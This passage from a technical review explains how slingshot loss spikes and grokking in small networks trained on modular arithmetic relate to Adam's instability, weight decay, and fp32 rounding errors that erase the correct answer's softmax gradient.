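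Does this refute the claim that grokking is absent without slingshots? That depends on whether normalization counts as explicit regularization. It adds no penalty to the loss and doesn't pull the weights towards zero, but it does put a hard limit on the logits. Since w · f lies between −1 and 1, every logit at τ = 0.25 lies between −4 and 4. Even if the correct answer has a logit of 4 and the 96 others all have −4, the residual probability is

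r = 96e^-8 / (1 + 96e^-8) ≈ 0.031

The network's confidence can therefore never exceed about 97%. It can't lower its loss indefinitely by scaling up its outputs, and its logit gradients never shrink to the tiny values that precede a slingshot.

On subtraction, the network again reached almost perfect validation accuracy at τ = 0.25, but training became unstable very late. This instability probably had a different cause from the spikes described earlier, because those start at margins of about 16, and at this temperature no two logits can differ by more than 8.

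Thilak and colleagues conclude from these experiments that controlling the weight norms "may be the most important factor for improving generalization". On this view, a slingshot helps because it stops the norm from growing, and weight decay or normalization can stop it with less disruption.

The suggestion is plausible, but slow norm growth can't be enough by itself. Gradient descent also keeps the norm from growing quickly, and Adam with ε = 10^-5 should too once the gradients are small, yet neither generalized on division. Normalization limits the size of the logits and also keeps the gradients from vanishing, and weight decay shrinks the weights while Adam keeps taking long steps. In all the successful runs, the network may keep changing its features after memorization instead of just scaling up its outputs. A slingshot could also cause this, since the features change most around the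 spikes.

### Necessary, sufficient or one route among several

People who say that slingshots cause grokking can mean quite different things, and the evidence bears on each of them differently.

They may mean that a network trained without explicit regularization must go through slingshots to grok. Thilak and colleagues' unregularized arithmetic runs all fit this claim, except the normalized networks, if those count as unregularized. But nearly all their runs without spikes had another disadvantage, either a large ε or gradient descent instead of Adam. A single unregularized network that grokked without spikes would refute the claim, and the best candidates are networks that still take Adam's long steps late in training.

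The claim that grokking follows the spikes may mean that any network that goes through enough spikes will grok. Some runs had slingshot cycles but no grokking, which rules this out unless one adds conditions about the data and the task. Those runs don't rule out a weaker version, that a spike makes generalization more likely or makes it happen earlier. Testing this requires measuring how individual spikes affect test performance.

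Or they may mean that spikes are one of several routes to grokking, a disturbance that can push a memorizing network towards the general solution when nothing else does. This interpretation best fits the weight-decay and normalization experiments, as well as the finding by Nanda and colleagues that many one-layer transformers grok with weight decay and no slingshots. It is also the hardest of the three to refute, because a network that generalizes without spikes may have taken another route. But it still assumes that spikes can help cause grokking, and none of these experiments isolates their effect. The long steps that Adam takes after memorization might cause the network to generalize, with the spikes as a side effect.

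## Spikes as an instability of Adam

If the spikes are a side effect of Adam's long steps, it should be possible to work out when a step becomes too long. There have been several attempts to do this, which attribute the spikes to the optimizer and the shape of the loss. In these accounts, a step overshoots the lowest point and lands higher up on the other side, and the next step overshoots by even more.

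The longest safe step depends on the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes. Take a single weight x with loss ½κx², where κ is the curvature. The gradient is κx, so gradient descent with learning rate η gives

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηκxₜ = (1 − ηκ)xₜ

If ηκ is above 2, the bracket is below −1, and the weight jumps from side to side, further out each time. Gradient descent is therefore stable only if κ < 2/η, which is 2,000 for a learning rate of 0.001.

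### A much stricter limit for small ε

Thilak and colleagues applied the same reasoning to a simplified Adam without running averages, in which each step is ηg / (|g| + ε). On the same loss,

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηκ / (κ|xₜ| + ε)) xₜ

The fraction must again stay below 2. It is largest close to the minimum, where |x| approaches zero and the fraction approaches ηκ/ε. So the weight is certain to converge if

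κ < 2ε/η

With many weights, the condition applies to the largest curvature in any direction. For ε = 10^-8 and η = 0.001, the limit is 2 × 10^-5, a hundred million times lower than the limit for gradient descent. Increasing ε to 10^-5 raises the limit to 0.02. This reasoning motivated the ε sweep on the division run.

However, the example doesn't produce a spike. When the curvature is above the limit, the weight ends up alternating between two points on opposite sides of the minimum, each about half a learning rate away. With κ = 1 and η = 0.001, the loss at those points is only about 10^-7. The example explains why Adam might fail to settle, but not why the loss would jump back to the level of random guessing.

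Thilak and colleagues also measured curvature in real runs on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Their measure was

uᵀHu / ‖u‖²

where u is the latest update to the weights and H is the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss. This gives the curvature in the direction in which the weights are moving. Each time the last-layer norm stopped growing, the curvature briefly peaked and then settled down.

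The timing fits their hypothesis that the weights jump when the curvature gets too large. But a loss spike would also produce such a peak if it had another cause. The second derivative of cross-entropy with respect to a logit is q(1 − q), where q is that answer's probability. For the correct answer, this is about 10^-7 when 1 − q is 10^-7, and about 0.01 when the network gives 97 answers equal probability. Curvature therefore tends to rise whenever the probability of the correct answer falls from near 1. A peak that clearly came before the rise in loss would be better evidence.

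### The edge of stability

Networks often train right at the stability limit. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) builds on a 2021 paper, also led by Cohen, about gradient descent that uses the full training set in every step. In such training, the largest curvature tends to rise to about 2/η and then stay near that value, a regime called the edge of stability. The loss fluctuates in the short run but keeps falling in the long run. Above this limit, the weight would diverge on the simple loss ½κx², but a network's weights usually don't, because the curvature of its loss changes as they move.

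Adam differs from gradient descent in two ways that matter here. It divides each weight's gradient by √v̂ + ε, which has the same effect on stability as dividing the curvature by that amount. The result is the preconditioned curvature. Adam also uses momentum, which raises the limit. To find the new limit, Cohen and colleagues treated the second moment as frozen at its current value. If κ now stands for the preconditioned curvature, the update becomes

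xₜ₊₁ = [(1 + β₁) − η(1 − β₁)κ] xₜ − β₁xₜ₋₁

Exactly at the limit, the weight flips its sign at every step without growing or shrinking, so xₜ₊₁ and xₜ₋₁ both equal −xₜ. Substituting this gives

κ = (2 + 2β₁) / ((1 − β₁)η)

For β₁ = 0.9 the limit is 38/η, which is 19 times the limit for gradient descent. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) suggests that this higher limit may be part of why Adam is so forgiving. The condition 2ε/η is the extreme case with no momentum and a second moment of zero, where the preconditioned curvature is κ/ε.

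Freezing the second moment is a good approximation. When Cohen and colleagues trained a fully connected network on all of CIFAR-10, the preconditioned curvature rose to about 38/η at every learning rate they tried and stayed there. This happened even with β₂ = 0.9, which lets the second moment change quickly.

They then examined 200 steps of a run with a small learning rate and saw a repeating cycle. The preconditioned curvature rose past the limit, and the weights began to oscillate more and more widely along one direction. The oscillations produced large gradients, which raised the second moment and so shortened Adam's steps. That brought the preconditioned curvature back below the limit, and the gradients shrank again. Meanwhile the ordinary curvature kept rising, since Adam can remain stable on a sharper loss by taking shorter steps.

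This resembles a small slingshot, but training at the edge of stability isn't enough to cause one. Cohen and colleagues found the same balance with eight adaptive methods, including Adagrad, which produced no slingshots in Thilak and colleagues' experiments. Small batches kept the preconditioned curvature further below the limit, which may be another reason slingshots are rare in ordinary training.

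Lewkowycz and colleagues described a different kind of overshoot, the catapult, in 2020. When gradient descent starts with a large learning rate, the loss can rise at first, then fall once the weights reach a region of lower curvature. Thilak and colleagues point out that, unlike a slingshot, a catapult happens early, does not repeat and needs no adaptive optimizer. The two may still end in a similar way, because Cohen and colleagues saw Adam, at a larger learning rate, resolve an instability by moving to a less curved region instead of shortening its steps.

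### When the second moment lags behind

Most overshoots at the edge of stability correct themselves before the loss rises much. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that an overshoot becomes a spike when Adam's second moment reacts too slowly.

Their simplest example is the loss ½x², on which gradient descent converges with any learning rate below 2. Adam with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99 makes steady progress at first, but then the loss suddenly shoots up, even with much smaller learning rates. A change in curvature can't be the cause, because the curvature is 1 everywhere. At every learning rate they tested, the loss shot up when η/√v̂ reached about 38, as the formula predicts.

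In one run, the preconditioned curvature crossed the limit at step 782, and the gradient then began to grow. A larger v would have shortened the steps, but v rises only when the squared gradient exceeds it, and the gradient was still far smaller than √v. So √v kept falling by about 0.5% per step until step 845, when the gradient had grown large enough to reverse the decline. A decline at that rate for 63 steps would raise the preconditioned curvature to about 37% above the limit. With β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.5, by contrast, v followed the gradient closely and the weight only oscillated.

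Bai and colleagues divide a spike into five stages:

1. The loss falls steadily.
2. The gradients shrink and v decays, so the preconditioned curvature rises.
3. The preconditioned curvature passes the limit. The overshoots grow while v is still falling, and the loss spikes.
4. The gradients become large enough to raise v, which shortens the steps.
5. The preconditioned curvature drops below the limit, and the loss falls again.

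They proved that Adam goes through all five stages on the loss ½x² when β₁ is zero and β₂ is close enough to 1. They also proved that gradually lowering the learning rate does not always help. If the learning rate is proportional to the step number raised to a power between −1 and 0, and β₂ is close enough to 1, the stability condition still fails at some point.

In a network with many weights, the loss can keep falling for a while after the limit has been passed in one direction. Bai and colleagues therefore use the curvature along the gradient to predict spikes. A gradient descent step of −ηg changes the loss by about

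−η‖g‖² + ½η² gᵀHg

so the loss rises when gᵀHg / ‖g‖² is above 2/η. For Adam they replace H with the preconditioned Hessian and scale it to account for momentum, which lets them keep 2/η as the limit.

They first tested this on small networks. One had two layers of width 20 and learned the function sin x + sin 4x from 200 points. Its largest preconditioned curvature exceeded the limit at ten points in training, but the loss spiked only seven times, and only when the curvature along the gradient also exceeded the limit. Another network learned a function of 50 variables. Its largest preconditioned curvature passed the limit at step 179, but the spike began at step 184, when the curvature along the gradient also passed it. Raising ε to 0.1 at that moment prevented the spike.

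The larger tests used transformers. One with about 10 million weights had seven spikes while training on artificial reasoning problems. Before each spike, the second moments of some layers were multiplied by 0.999003 per step, almost exactly β₂ = 0.999, so new gradients contributed almost nothing. Random batches made the curvature noisy, so Bai and colleagues used a rule that required it to stay above the limit for three steps in a row. The rule matched all seven spikes, but it uses the step after the one being tested, so it's better at confirming spikes than forecasting them. In a language model with 187 million weights, a lower β₂ made spikes less frequent.

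This is a good account of how Adam can produce spikes in general. It also fits the absence of slingshots at large ε and under Adagrad.

Other findings fit this account less well. Bai and colleagues expect only oscillations when β₁ and β₂ are both zero, because v then equals the current squared gradient and can't lag behind it. Thilak and colleagues, however, saw slingshots with exactly those settings. The account also works best when the curvature stays steady while the gradients shrink, but Liu and colleagues object that under cross-entropy the curvature vanishes too.

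### A flat core with steep walls

*Beyond Quadratic Loss* (Tang, Chen and Liu, 2026) offers a possible answer to that objection. The curvature at a point describes the loss only very close to that point, and Adam's steps may move the weights well outside that region.

In one experiment, a one-layer transformer was trained on division modulo 53. The loss was then computed, at a moment shortly before a spike, along a straight line in the direction of the gradient as rescaled by Adam. Near the lowest point on this line, the loss was almost flat and grew roughly with the square of the distance. Within a few millionths of a unit of that point, it began to grow with roughly the eleventh power. A typical update moved the weights 6.3 × 10^-6 along the line, which was far enough to reach the steep part.

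The exponentials in the cross-entropy loss can explain this shape. When the network is confident, each wrong answer adds about exp(−Δ) to an example's loss, where Δ is its margin below the correct answer. Moving a distance s along the line changes this to about exp(−Δ + cs), where c is how fast the margin falls. In the transformer, the margins averaged about 17, so the loss was almost zero, but the values of c had a standard deviation of about 230,000. For a wrong answer whose margin falls at that rate, one typical update multiplies its contribution to the loss by more than four. The contributions with the largest c grow much faster.

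Tang and colleagues also mapped which values of β₁ and β₂ lead to spikes in six kinds of network. In all six, for a given β₁, spikes appeared once β₂ exceeded a threshold. According to their fitted formulas, the threshold at β₁ = 0.9 is about 0.73 for the division transformer and about 0.987 for the simple quadratic loss. The original division run used β₂ = 0.98, which is well above the transformer's threshold but below the quadratic one, where no large spikes would be expected. The simple examples seem to show the right kind of instability but underestimate how easily it occurs with cross-entropy.

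The margins make the cause harder to identify, though, because their average of 17 is just past the value of about 16 at which rounding starts to distort the loss in 32-bit arithmetic. At that precision, steep walls and rounding errors could both contribute to the same spike.

### Weight decay and the hinge-loss explanation

None of these accounts needs the gradient to disappear completely. Under hinge loss it does, and the forum post on sparse parity worked out what happens next. The network had 128 hidden units and learned from strings of 40 bits, three of which mattered. It trained with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.01. The hinge loss was

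max(0, 1 − yŷ)

where ŷ is the network's output and y is the correct answer, written as 1 or −1. Once yŷ is at least 1 for every training example, the loss and its gradient are exactly zero.

With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the first moment then shrinks by 10% per step and the second by 0.1%. But AdamW applies weight decay separately from the gradient, so the weights keep shrinking until yŷ drops below 1 for some example, which the post describes as drifting into a wall of the zero-loss region.

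Suppose the gradient there is g, and both averages have decayed to almost nothing. Then m is about 0.1g and v is about 0.001g². Ignoring ε, the step is

η × 0.1 / √0.001 = √10 η ≈ 3.2η

Under a steady gradient the step would be η. If the following gradients are the same, the steps keep growing, to about 6.6η after a dozen steps, because m builds up faster than √v. The push is outwards because the weights were shrinking when they hit the wall. In one run the weights also reached a wall twice without a slingshot, perhaps because v had not yet decayed far enough.

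The factor √10 comes from the values of β₁ and β₂. With β₂ = 0.99, the first step is no larger than usual, but the post still reports slingshots, which seemed smaller and more frequent. With the division run's β₂ of 0.98, the first step would be only 0.7η, and later steps would never rise much above 1.5η even if the gradient stayed constant. An oversized first step is therefore unlikely to be the main cause in that run.

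Under cross-entropy the gradient never reaches zero in exact arithmetic, but the post found that it became small enough for v to decay exponentially. To test whether the old averages matter, the author reset AdamW's averages and step counter just before each slingshot. Adam's corrections for averages that start at zero then apply again, so the first step after a reset is η instead of √10 η. The spikes became much smaller but didn't disappear, and each reset helped only for a time. The decayed averages evidently make the spikes worse. The remaining spikes may have another cause, although the resets could also have produced them, since each is a sudden change to training.

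The post's explanation also doesn't match the cycle in the division run. In the post, the weights shrink before a spike and jump outwards during it, whereas in Thilak and colleagues' cycle the last-layer norm grows before the spike. The norm tracked in the post was the input layer's, which might explain some of the difference, but the spikes could also come from two separate instabilities that look alike in the training loss.

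The author's replication attempts also support this explanation. Slingshots did not appear when the author used plain Adam instead of AdamW. In plain Adam, weight decay is part of the gradient, so the moving averages can approach zero only if the decay and the slope of the loss cancel, and then the weights hardly move. The author also saw no slingshots with weight decay set to zero, or with β₁ and β₂ both set to zero, although Thilak and colleagues report them in both cases.

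The failed replication with zero weight decay probably reflects the small network and the task, since Liu and colleagues also got spikes without weight decay. The conflict over β₁ = β₂ = 0 is harder to resolve, because the failed replication agrees with what Bai and colleagues would predict. The post suggests that late training under adaptive optimizers may have several sources of instability that all look like slingshots.

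### What brings the gradients back?

The hinge-loss explanation depends on weight decay to push the weights into a wall. The division run had no weight decay, and its gradients kept pushing the weights towards larger margins, away from any such wall. Something else must therefore have made the gradients large again.

On a quadratic loss, the instability can produce large gradients on its own by amplifying a tiny oscillation. But the preconditioned curvature must first exceed the stability limit, and under cross-entropy it might not if the curvature shrinks as fast as Adam's denominator. Tang and colleagues describe steep walls that could compensate for this, but they do not explain why the flat region narrows during training until a normal step can reach its edge.

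Barron and colleagues agree that a spike occurs when Adam divides returning gradients by a denominator that has become very small. But like Liu and colleagues, they trace the disappearance and return of those gradients to rounding in the loss calculation. In both groups' experiments, calculating the loss more accurately removed the spikes.

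## How rounding erases the correct answer's gradient

The rounding error behind both groups' explanations comes from one addition inside the softmax. The computer adds a very small number to 1 and gets exactly 1. The rounding changes the total by less than one part in ten million, which would normally be harmless. But a later step subtracts 1, which leaves 0 instead of the small number.

### Adding a small number to 1

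Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the scale. For example, a decimal version with eight significant digits can hold both 1.0000000 and 1.0000000 × 10^-8 exactly. But their sum, 1.00000001, needs nine digits, so the computer rounds it to 1.0000000 and the small number is lost. Prieto and colleagues call this an absorption error.

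The 32-bit format, fp32, keeps 24 binary digits. The next number it can hold after 1 is 1 + 2^-23, or about 1.00000012. The machine rounds to the nearest number available, so adding less than half of that gap (2^-24, or about 6 × 10^-8) to 1 gives exactly 1. Near zero, fp32 can hold numbers as small as about 10^-38. It can therefore store a number like 10^-8 by itself, but rounding removes that number when it is added to something much larger.

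### The standard calculation, line by line

Software doesn't exponentiate the logits directly, because in fp32 the result overflows once a logit exceeds about 88. It first subtracts the largest logit from all of them, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Barron and colleagues show what can still go wrong with three logits, 9, −9 and −9, where the first answer is correct. In fp32 the calculation runs as follows:

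1. Subtract the largest logit: 0, −18, −18.
2. Take exponentials: 1, 1.523 × 10^-8, 1.523 × 10^-8.
3. Add them up. The exact total is about 1.00000003, but the computer gets 1.
4. Divide each exponential by the total: 1, 1.523 × 10^-8, 1.523 × 10^-8.
5. Subtract the targets 1, 0 and 0 to get the gradients: 0, 1.523 × 10^-8, 1.523 × 10^-8.

| Gradient | Correct answer | Each wrong answer | Sum of all three |
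|---|---|---|---|
| True | −3.046 × 10^-8 | +1.523 × 10^-8 | 0 |
| Computed | 0 | +1.523 × 10^-8 | +3.046 × 10^-8 |

The loss is the logarithm of the total in step 3, so it comes out as 0 instead of 3.046 × 10^-8.

The wrong answers' gradients stay accurate because the numerator of each is a single exponential, and the error in the denominator changes them by only three parts in a hundred million. They remain nonzero until the logit difference reaches about 88, when the exponentials become too small for fp32. Until then, training still pushes the wrong answers' logits down but no longer pushes the correct one up, and the gradients no longer sum to zero. Prieto and colleagues named this softmax collapse.

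Software could avoid this rounding error by computing the gradient on the correct logit as minus the sum of the other gradients, which is its true value. Adding a few tiny numbers together doesn't round them away. Barron and colleagues' repair does the equivalent by leaving the correct answer out of the sum in step 3, so the small numbers are never added to a 1.

### The margin at which it happens

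Barron and colleagues measure the logit margin against all the wrong answers together:

Δ = z(correct) − log Σ exp(z(wrong))

With this definition, the total in step 3 is exactly 1 + exp(−Δ). Maaz (2026), in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, derives the threshold from this total. A format with b binary digits loses the exp(−Δ) term when it is below 2^-b, or equivalently when Δ is above b × log 2.

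| Format | Binary digits | Margin at which collapse starts | Residual probability at that margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 (16 bits) | 8 | 5.5 | 0.4% |
| fp32 (32 bits) | 24 | 16.6 | 6 × 10^-8 |
| fp64 (64 bits) | 53 | 36.7 | 1.1 × 10^-16 |

In the example, the margin is 18 − log 2, or about 17.3, just past the fp32 threshold. The bf16 threshold is much lower. If software calculates the loss in bf16, a network that assigns the correct answer a probability of 99.7% already gets no gradient on that answer.

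Maaz also used a testing program to search for inputs that break the zero-sum rule in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. In fp64, it found the logits 0 and 37, just past the threshold of 36.7. The derivative of the more likely answer's probability with respect to its own logit was exactly zero, while the derivative with respect to the other logit was about −8.5 × 10^-17.

The computed gradient on the correct logit jumps to zero when the margin rises past 16.6. Just below this threshold, the total rounds up to 1 + 2^-23, and the gradient comes out as −1.2 × 10^-7, twice its true size. If an example's margin falls back below the threshold, its gradient therefore returns all at once.

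Liu and colleagues put the fp32 threshold at about 16 instead of Maaz's 16.6. They assume that adding a number to 1 leaves it unchanged if the number is smaller than 2^-23, the gap between 1 and the next larger fp32 number. This gives 23 × log 2 ≈ 15.9. Maaz uses half that gap and gets 24 × log 2 ≈ 16.6, which is correct for a machine that rounds to the nearest number. For example, such a machine adds 10^-7 to 1 and gets 1.00000012, because it rounds the sum up to the next fp32 number.

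Liu and colleagues also define the margin differently, as the lead over the single most likely wrong answer. The two definitions agree when one wrong answer dominates the rest, but they can differ a lot in modular arithmetic. Suppose the correct logit is 16 above each of 96 equal wrong ones. Together the wrong answers weigh 96 times as much as one of them, so Δ is 16 − log 96, or about 11.4, which is far from collapse. The lead would have to reach about 21.2. (The order of addition matters too. Software that adds the 96 small numbers to 1 one at a time loses each of them separately, at a lead of 16.6.)

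### Early signs that precision mattered

Nanda and colleagues found the first link between rounding and slingshots, but they mention it only in an appendix. Their two-layer transformers had pronounced slingshots, which they suspected came from the way adaptive optimizers handle gradients of very different sizes. They then produced slingshots in a one-layer transformer by deliberately lowering the precision of the loss calculation. They reasoned that lower precision rounds many gradients to zero, which makes the differences in size much greater. They give no curves or number of runs for this result, but it is consistent with a rounding explanation.

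In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) tried to shorten the delay before grokking by training a small network first and transferring its learned encoding of the numbers to a larger one. The accuracy of some of their networks oscillated, and they linked this to slingshots and large learning rates. Liu and colleagues credit them with finding that 64-bit arithmetic could reduce the slingshot effect.

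To narrow down the source, Liu and colleagues then kept the network's weights in fp32 and converted only the logits to fp64 for the loss calculation. The spikes disappeared, so the rounding that remained in the rest of the network was not enough to cause them.

### Collapse can stop learning

Prieto and colleagues instead set out to explain a result that had no good explanation. Networks trained without regularization sometimes grok when they have plenty of training data but usually fail to when they have little.

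In one experiment, researchers trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 units on addition modulo 113. They used AdamW with no weight decay and the whole training set in every step, and they tracked the share of training examples that had collapsed, meaning that rounding had erased the correct answer's gradient. On the larger training sets, test accuracy began to rise without any regularization but stopped when collapse set in. When they calculated the softmax in fp64 instead of fp32, collapse set in later and test accuracy rose higher. With a 16-bit format, collapse set in earlier and test accuracy was lower.

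When 40% of the table was used for training, collapse came before test accuracy improved at all. This could explain why regularization matters more when data is scarce. A small training set is easier to memorize, so the margins reach the threshold sooner. But fp64 did not produce grokking on the 40% set either, so the precision experiment directly supports this explanation only for the larger sets.

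Changing the number format is a good test because it leaves the network, the data and the optimizer unchanged. In a second test, Prieto and colleagues took a network that was generalizing and multiplied the correct answer's logit by zero from step 6,000 on, which removes that logit's gradient. Generalization stopped, much as it does in a natural collapse. However, setting the logit to zero also changes the wrong answers' probabilities and therefore their gradients, so the missing gradient may not be the only reason generalization stopped.

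Collapse does not depend on Adam. It also ended progress when Prieto and colleagues used gradient descent with the learning rate divided by the gradient's norm at each step, which kept the steps from shrinking with the gradient.

Experiments with ordinary gradient descent ran into a second absorption error before they could show grokking. Near 0.1, neighbouring fp32 numbers are about 7 × 10^-9 apart, so with a learning rate of 0.001, a weight of 0.1 does not change if its gradient is below about 4 × 10^-6. As the gradients shrank, a growing share of the updates left the weights unchanged. This is another reason to distrust gradient descent as a control for slingshots, since some of its weights may not be moving. Adam mostly avoids the problem because it scales small gradients up.

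Prieto and colleagues also saw learning stop before collapse in some of their own runs because Adam's ε was too large. This supports the suspicion that the largest ε in the division sweep prevented grokking by shortening the steps.

### Larger logits, same answers

Prieto and colleagues attribute the large margins to naïve loss minimization, in which training scales up all the logits by the same factor. In many networks, scaling up all the weights equally is enough to do this. If a network has three layers and no bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its output), making all its weights 1% larger multiplies every logit by 1.01³, or about 1.03. The rule is no longer exact when a network has bias terms, but Prieto and colleagues found that the updates aligned with the scaling direction about as closely with them as without them. In a one-layer transformer, the alignment was strongest in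 the weights that encode the input symbols and those that produce the logits.

Growth of this kind soon leads to collapse. Doubling logits of 20, 10 and 0 raises their margin from about 10 to about 20, past the fp32 threshold. This doesn't improve the network's answers, and it removes the gradient that might have improved them.

How easily the network can memorize also matters. Prieto and colleagues made memorizing harder by replacing the usual 113-entry encoding of each number with a random 14-bit string. Training and test accuracy then rose together, without regularization.

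### StableMax

To find out whether collapse was really what prevented grokking, Prieto and colleagues built a loss that is much less prone to it. Their StableMax function replaces the exponential in the softmax with

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and s(x) = 1 / (1 − x) if x < 0

and then divides by the total as usual. For the logits 9, −9 and −9, the values of s are 10, 0.1 and 0.1. The total is 10.2, and the probability of the correct answer is about 0.98. Adding 0.1 to 10 loses nothing that matters. The gradient on the correct logit is about −0.002, roughly 64,000 times as large as the true softmax gradient for the same logits.

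With this loss, the fully connected network grokked three common tasks without regularization. One was modular arithmetic, where the network had stayed at chance when trained on the same 40% of the table with the ordinary loss. Its weights grew substantially while it generalized, so grokking doesn't require the weights to shrink, as they typically do under weight decay.

This shows that the network could grok on this data without regularization. It is weaker evidence that rounding alone had been preventing grokking, because StableMax changes much more than the rounding. Even with unlimited precision, it would give a confident network far larger gradients than softmax does. Barron and colleagues' repaired softmax allows a cleaner test because it calculates the original loss, just more accurately.

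Prieto and colleagues tried several other changes to the loss:

- A penalty on the size of the logits led to grokking.
- So did replacing the exponential with the polynomial 1 + x + x²/2.
- Dividing the logits by 100,000 only delayed collapse, presumably because the network could make up for it by growing larger logits.
- Label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct answer slightly below 1, prevented collapse but led to only partial generalization.

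StableMax only postpones the problem. If the correct logit is x and a single wrong one is −x, the ratio of their s values is (1 + x)², so fp32 rounding drops the smaller value from their sum only when x passes about 4,000. Networks do reach logits of that order. In Barron and colleagues' runs on addition modulo 31, the margins under StableMax ended in the thousands.

StableMax is also not a good general replacement for the softmax. Prieto and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on Wikipedia text. The correct next token was among the model's five best guesses 60.5% of the time with the ordinary loss, but only 51.9% of the time with StableMax. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 65.9%.

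### Blocking the growth

Their other remedy leaves the loss alone and changes the optimizer. ⊥Grad, pronounced "ortho-grad", removes the part of the gradient that points along the current weights:

g⊥ = g − (θ · g / θ · θ) θ

For example, if two weights are θ = (3, 4) and their gradient is g = (−1, −2), gradient descent would move them in the direction (1, 2), which mostly lengthens the weight vector. The formula subtracts (−1.32, −1.76) from the gradient and leaves (0.32, −0.24), which is at right angles to the weight vector. The gradient's length falls from 2.24 to 0.4, and the step turns the weight vector but barely lengthens it.

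In Prieto and colleagues' experiments on addition and subtraction modulo 113, networks that used ⊥Grad generalized without a long period of memorization first. With the gradient-descent version of ⊥Grad, test accuracy reached 100% within 400 steps. On modular addition, ⊥Grad was also faster than the best weight decay setting they found, although it has nothing to tune. When weight decay was too strong, at λ = 8, the network never fully generalized.

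StableMax lets the logits grow, and the network still groks, but late, so logit growth alone does not prevent generalization. ⊥Grad blocks the growth and removes most of the delay, which suggests that the growth causes the delay. Adam may also contribute to the speed-up. After ⊥Grad removes the dominant part of the gradient, Adam scales up the rest, so the useful part gets larger steps.

Prieto and colleagues explain weight decay in similar terms. At first, scaling up the logits lowers the loss by more than it raises the weight penalty, so the network increases its weights and memorizes. Eventually the two effects balance, and only changes that do more than scale the logits still reduce the sum of loss and penalty.

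### A guess about slingshots

Thilak and colleagues' division network grokked without weight decay, which is odd if collapse stops learning. In an appendix, Prieto and colleagues suggest that slingshots got the network out of collapse. They distinguish slingshots from collapse because slingshots appear only with adaptive optimizers and can lead to grokking, whereas collapse can affect any network with a softmax loss and prevents grokking. But they suspect the two are connected: when some examples lose their gradients, Adam's second moment may shrink quickly, until a very large step moves the network out of the collapsed state and learning can resume.

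On this view, a spike helps because it restores gradients that rounding had erased. A network that never loses its gradients to rounding should therefore be able to grok without spikes.

Prieto and colleagues offered this as one possible mechanism and left open whether collapse causes slingshots at all. They also didn't explain what brings larger gradients back once most examples have collapsed. On a collapsed example, only the wrong answers still have gradients. These are tiny, but the gradients across all answers no longer sum to zero, and Adam can turn tiny gradients into long steps.

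## From rounding error to norm growth and spike

On a collapsed example, the computed gradients on the logits add up to the residual probability r instead of zero. According to Liu and colleagues, this surplus pushes the average row of last-layer weights and the average feature vector in opposite directions, and the growth of each speeds up the other's. They call this loop numerical feature inflation. In their explanation, it continues until some training examples get their missing gradients back while Adam's denominator is still tiny, and the resulting step causes the loss spike.

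Although r is only about 6 × 10^-8 at the fp32 threshold, a steady gradient of that size produces 86% of a full Adam step at the default ε.

### The feedback loop

Let w̄ be the average of the K rows of last-layer weights (one row per answer) and h̄ the average feature vector over the training examples. For an example with features h, the gradient on row k is (qₖ − yₖ)h. After collapse the correct answer contributes nothing and the wrong answers contribute r in total, so the gradients on the rows add up to rh. The gradient on the average row is this sum divided by K. If every class has equally many examples and r is about the same for all of them, a step of gradient descent changes the average row by

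Δw̄ = −(ηr/K) h̄

So w̄ drifts in the direction opposite to h̄.

The features also get a gradient from the last layer, equal to the sum of (qₖ − yₖ)wₖ over all answers. Each row wₖ consists of the average w̄ plus a part specific to that answer. In the sum, w̄ appears multiplied by the total of the logit gradients. That total is zero in exact arithmetic, so w̄ drops out. After collapse it is r, and the features move by an extra −ηr w̄. Averaged over the examples, the answer-specific parts roughly cancel, which leaves

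Δh̄ = −ηr w̄

Since w̄ already points away from h̄, this step makes h̄ longer. A longer h̄ then pushes w̄ away faster.

Combining the two rules gives the speed. At each step, the vector h̄ − √K w̄ grows by a factor of

1 + ηr/√K

while h̄ + √K w̄ shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηr/√K. Eventually the shrinking combination is negligible, so w̄ is close to −h̄/√K. The two averages then point in exactly opposite directions, and both grow exponentially for as long as r stays constant.

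Liu and colleagues saw this pattern in their training runs. The average feature vector grew slowly until most examples had collapsed, then rapidly. The cosine similarity between w̄ and h̄ approached −1, as the derivation predicts. Every logit contains the term w̄ · h̄, which became increasingly negative, so even the logits of correct answers fell far below zero.

### Neural collapse and the other assumptions

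The derivation treats all examples of a class as nearly identical and all classes as interchangeable. This is approximately true in a state called neural collapse, which has nothing to do with softmax collapse despite the name. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that image classifiers approach this state when training continues after the training error has reached zero. They described four changes:

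1. The feature vectors of all examples in a class converge to the class average.
2. The class averages, measured from the overall average, become equally long and spread out at equal angles, as far apart as possible.
3. The rows of the last layer line up with these class averages, apart from their scale.
4. The network picks whichever class has the nearest average.

With three classes, the averages point 120° apart. In general, with K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two averages is −1/(K − 1), so the averages for the 97 answers of modular division are almost at right angles to each other.

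Rounding breaks the third condition, because all the rows acquire a common part w̄. Liu and colleagues therefore apply the condition to the rows after subtracting w̄. They also need w̄ to be perpendicular to the directions that separate the classes. For networks with ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, they rely on an earlier proof that the class averages themselves become perpendicular to each other. If the averages are also equally long, h̄ is perpendicular to all the differences between them.

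These conditions seem stricter than slingshots require. Papyan and colleagues trained with stochastic gradient descent and weight decay, whereas the slingshot runs used Adam, mostly without weight decay. Transformers also show slingshots, although the features entering their last layer can usually be negative.

The derivation also treats the features as if training could move them directly, but in a real network they move only when the weights of earlier layers change. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be too simple for shallow networks. It also makes the growth rate a rough guide at best.

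### How fast the loop runs under Adam

The proof covers plain gradient descent, which would take far too long to produce a slingshot this way. With η = 0.001, K = 97 and r = 6 × 10^-8, the averages grow by about 6 parts in 10^12 per step, so doubling them would take roughly 100 billion steps.

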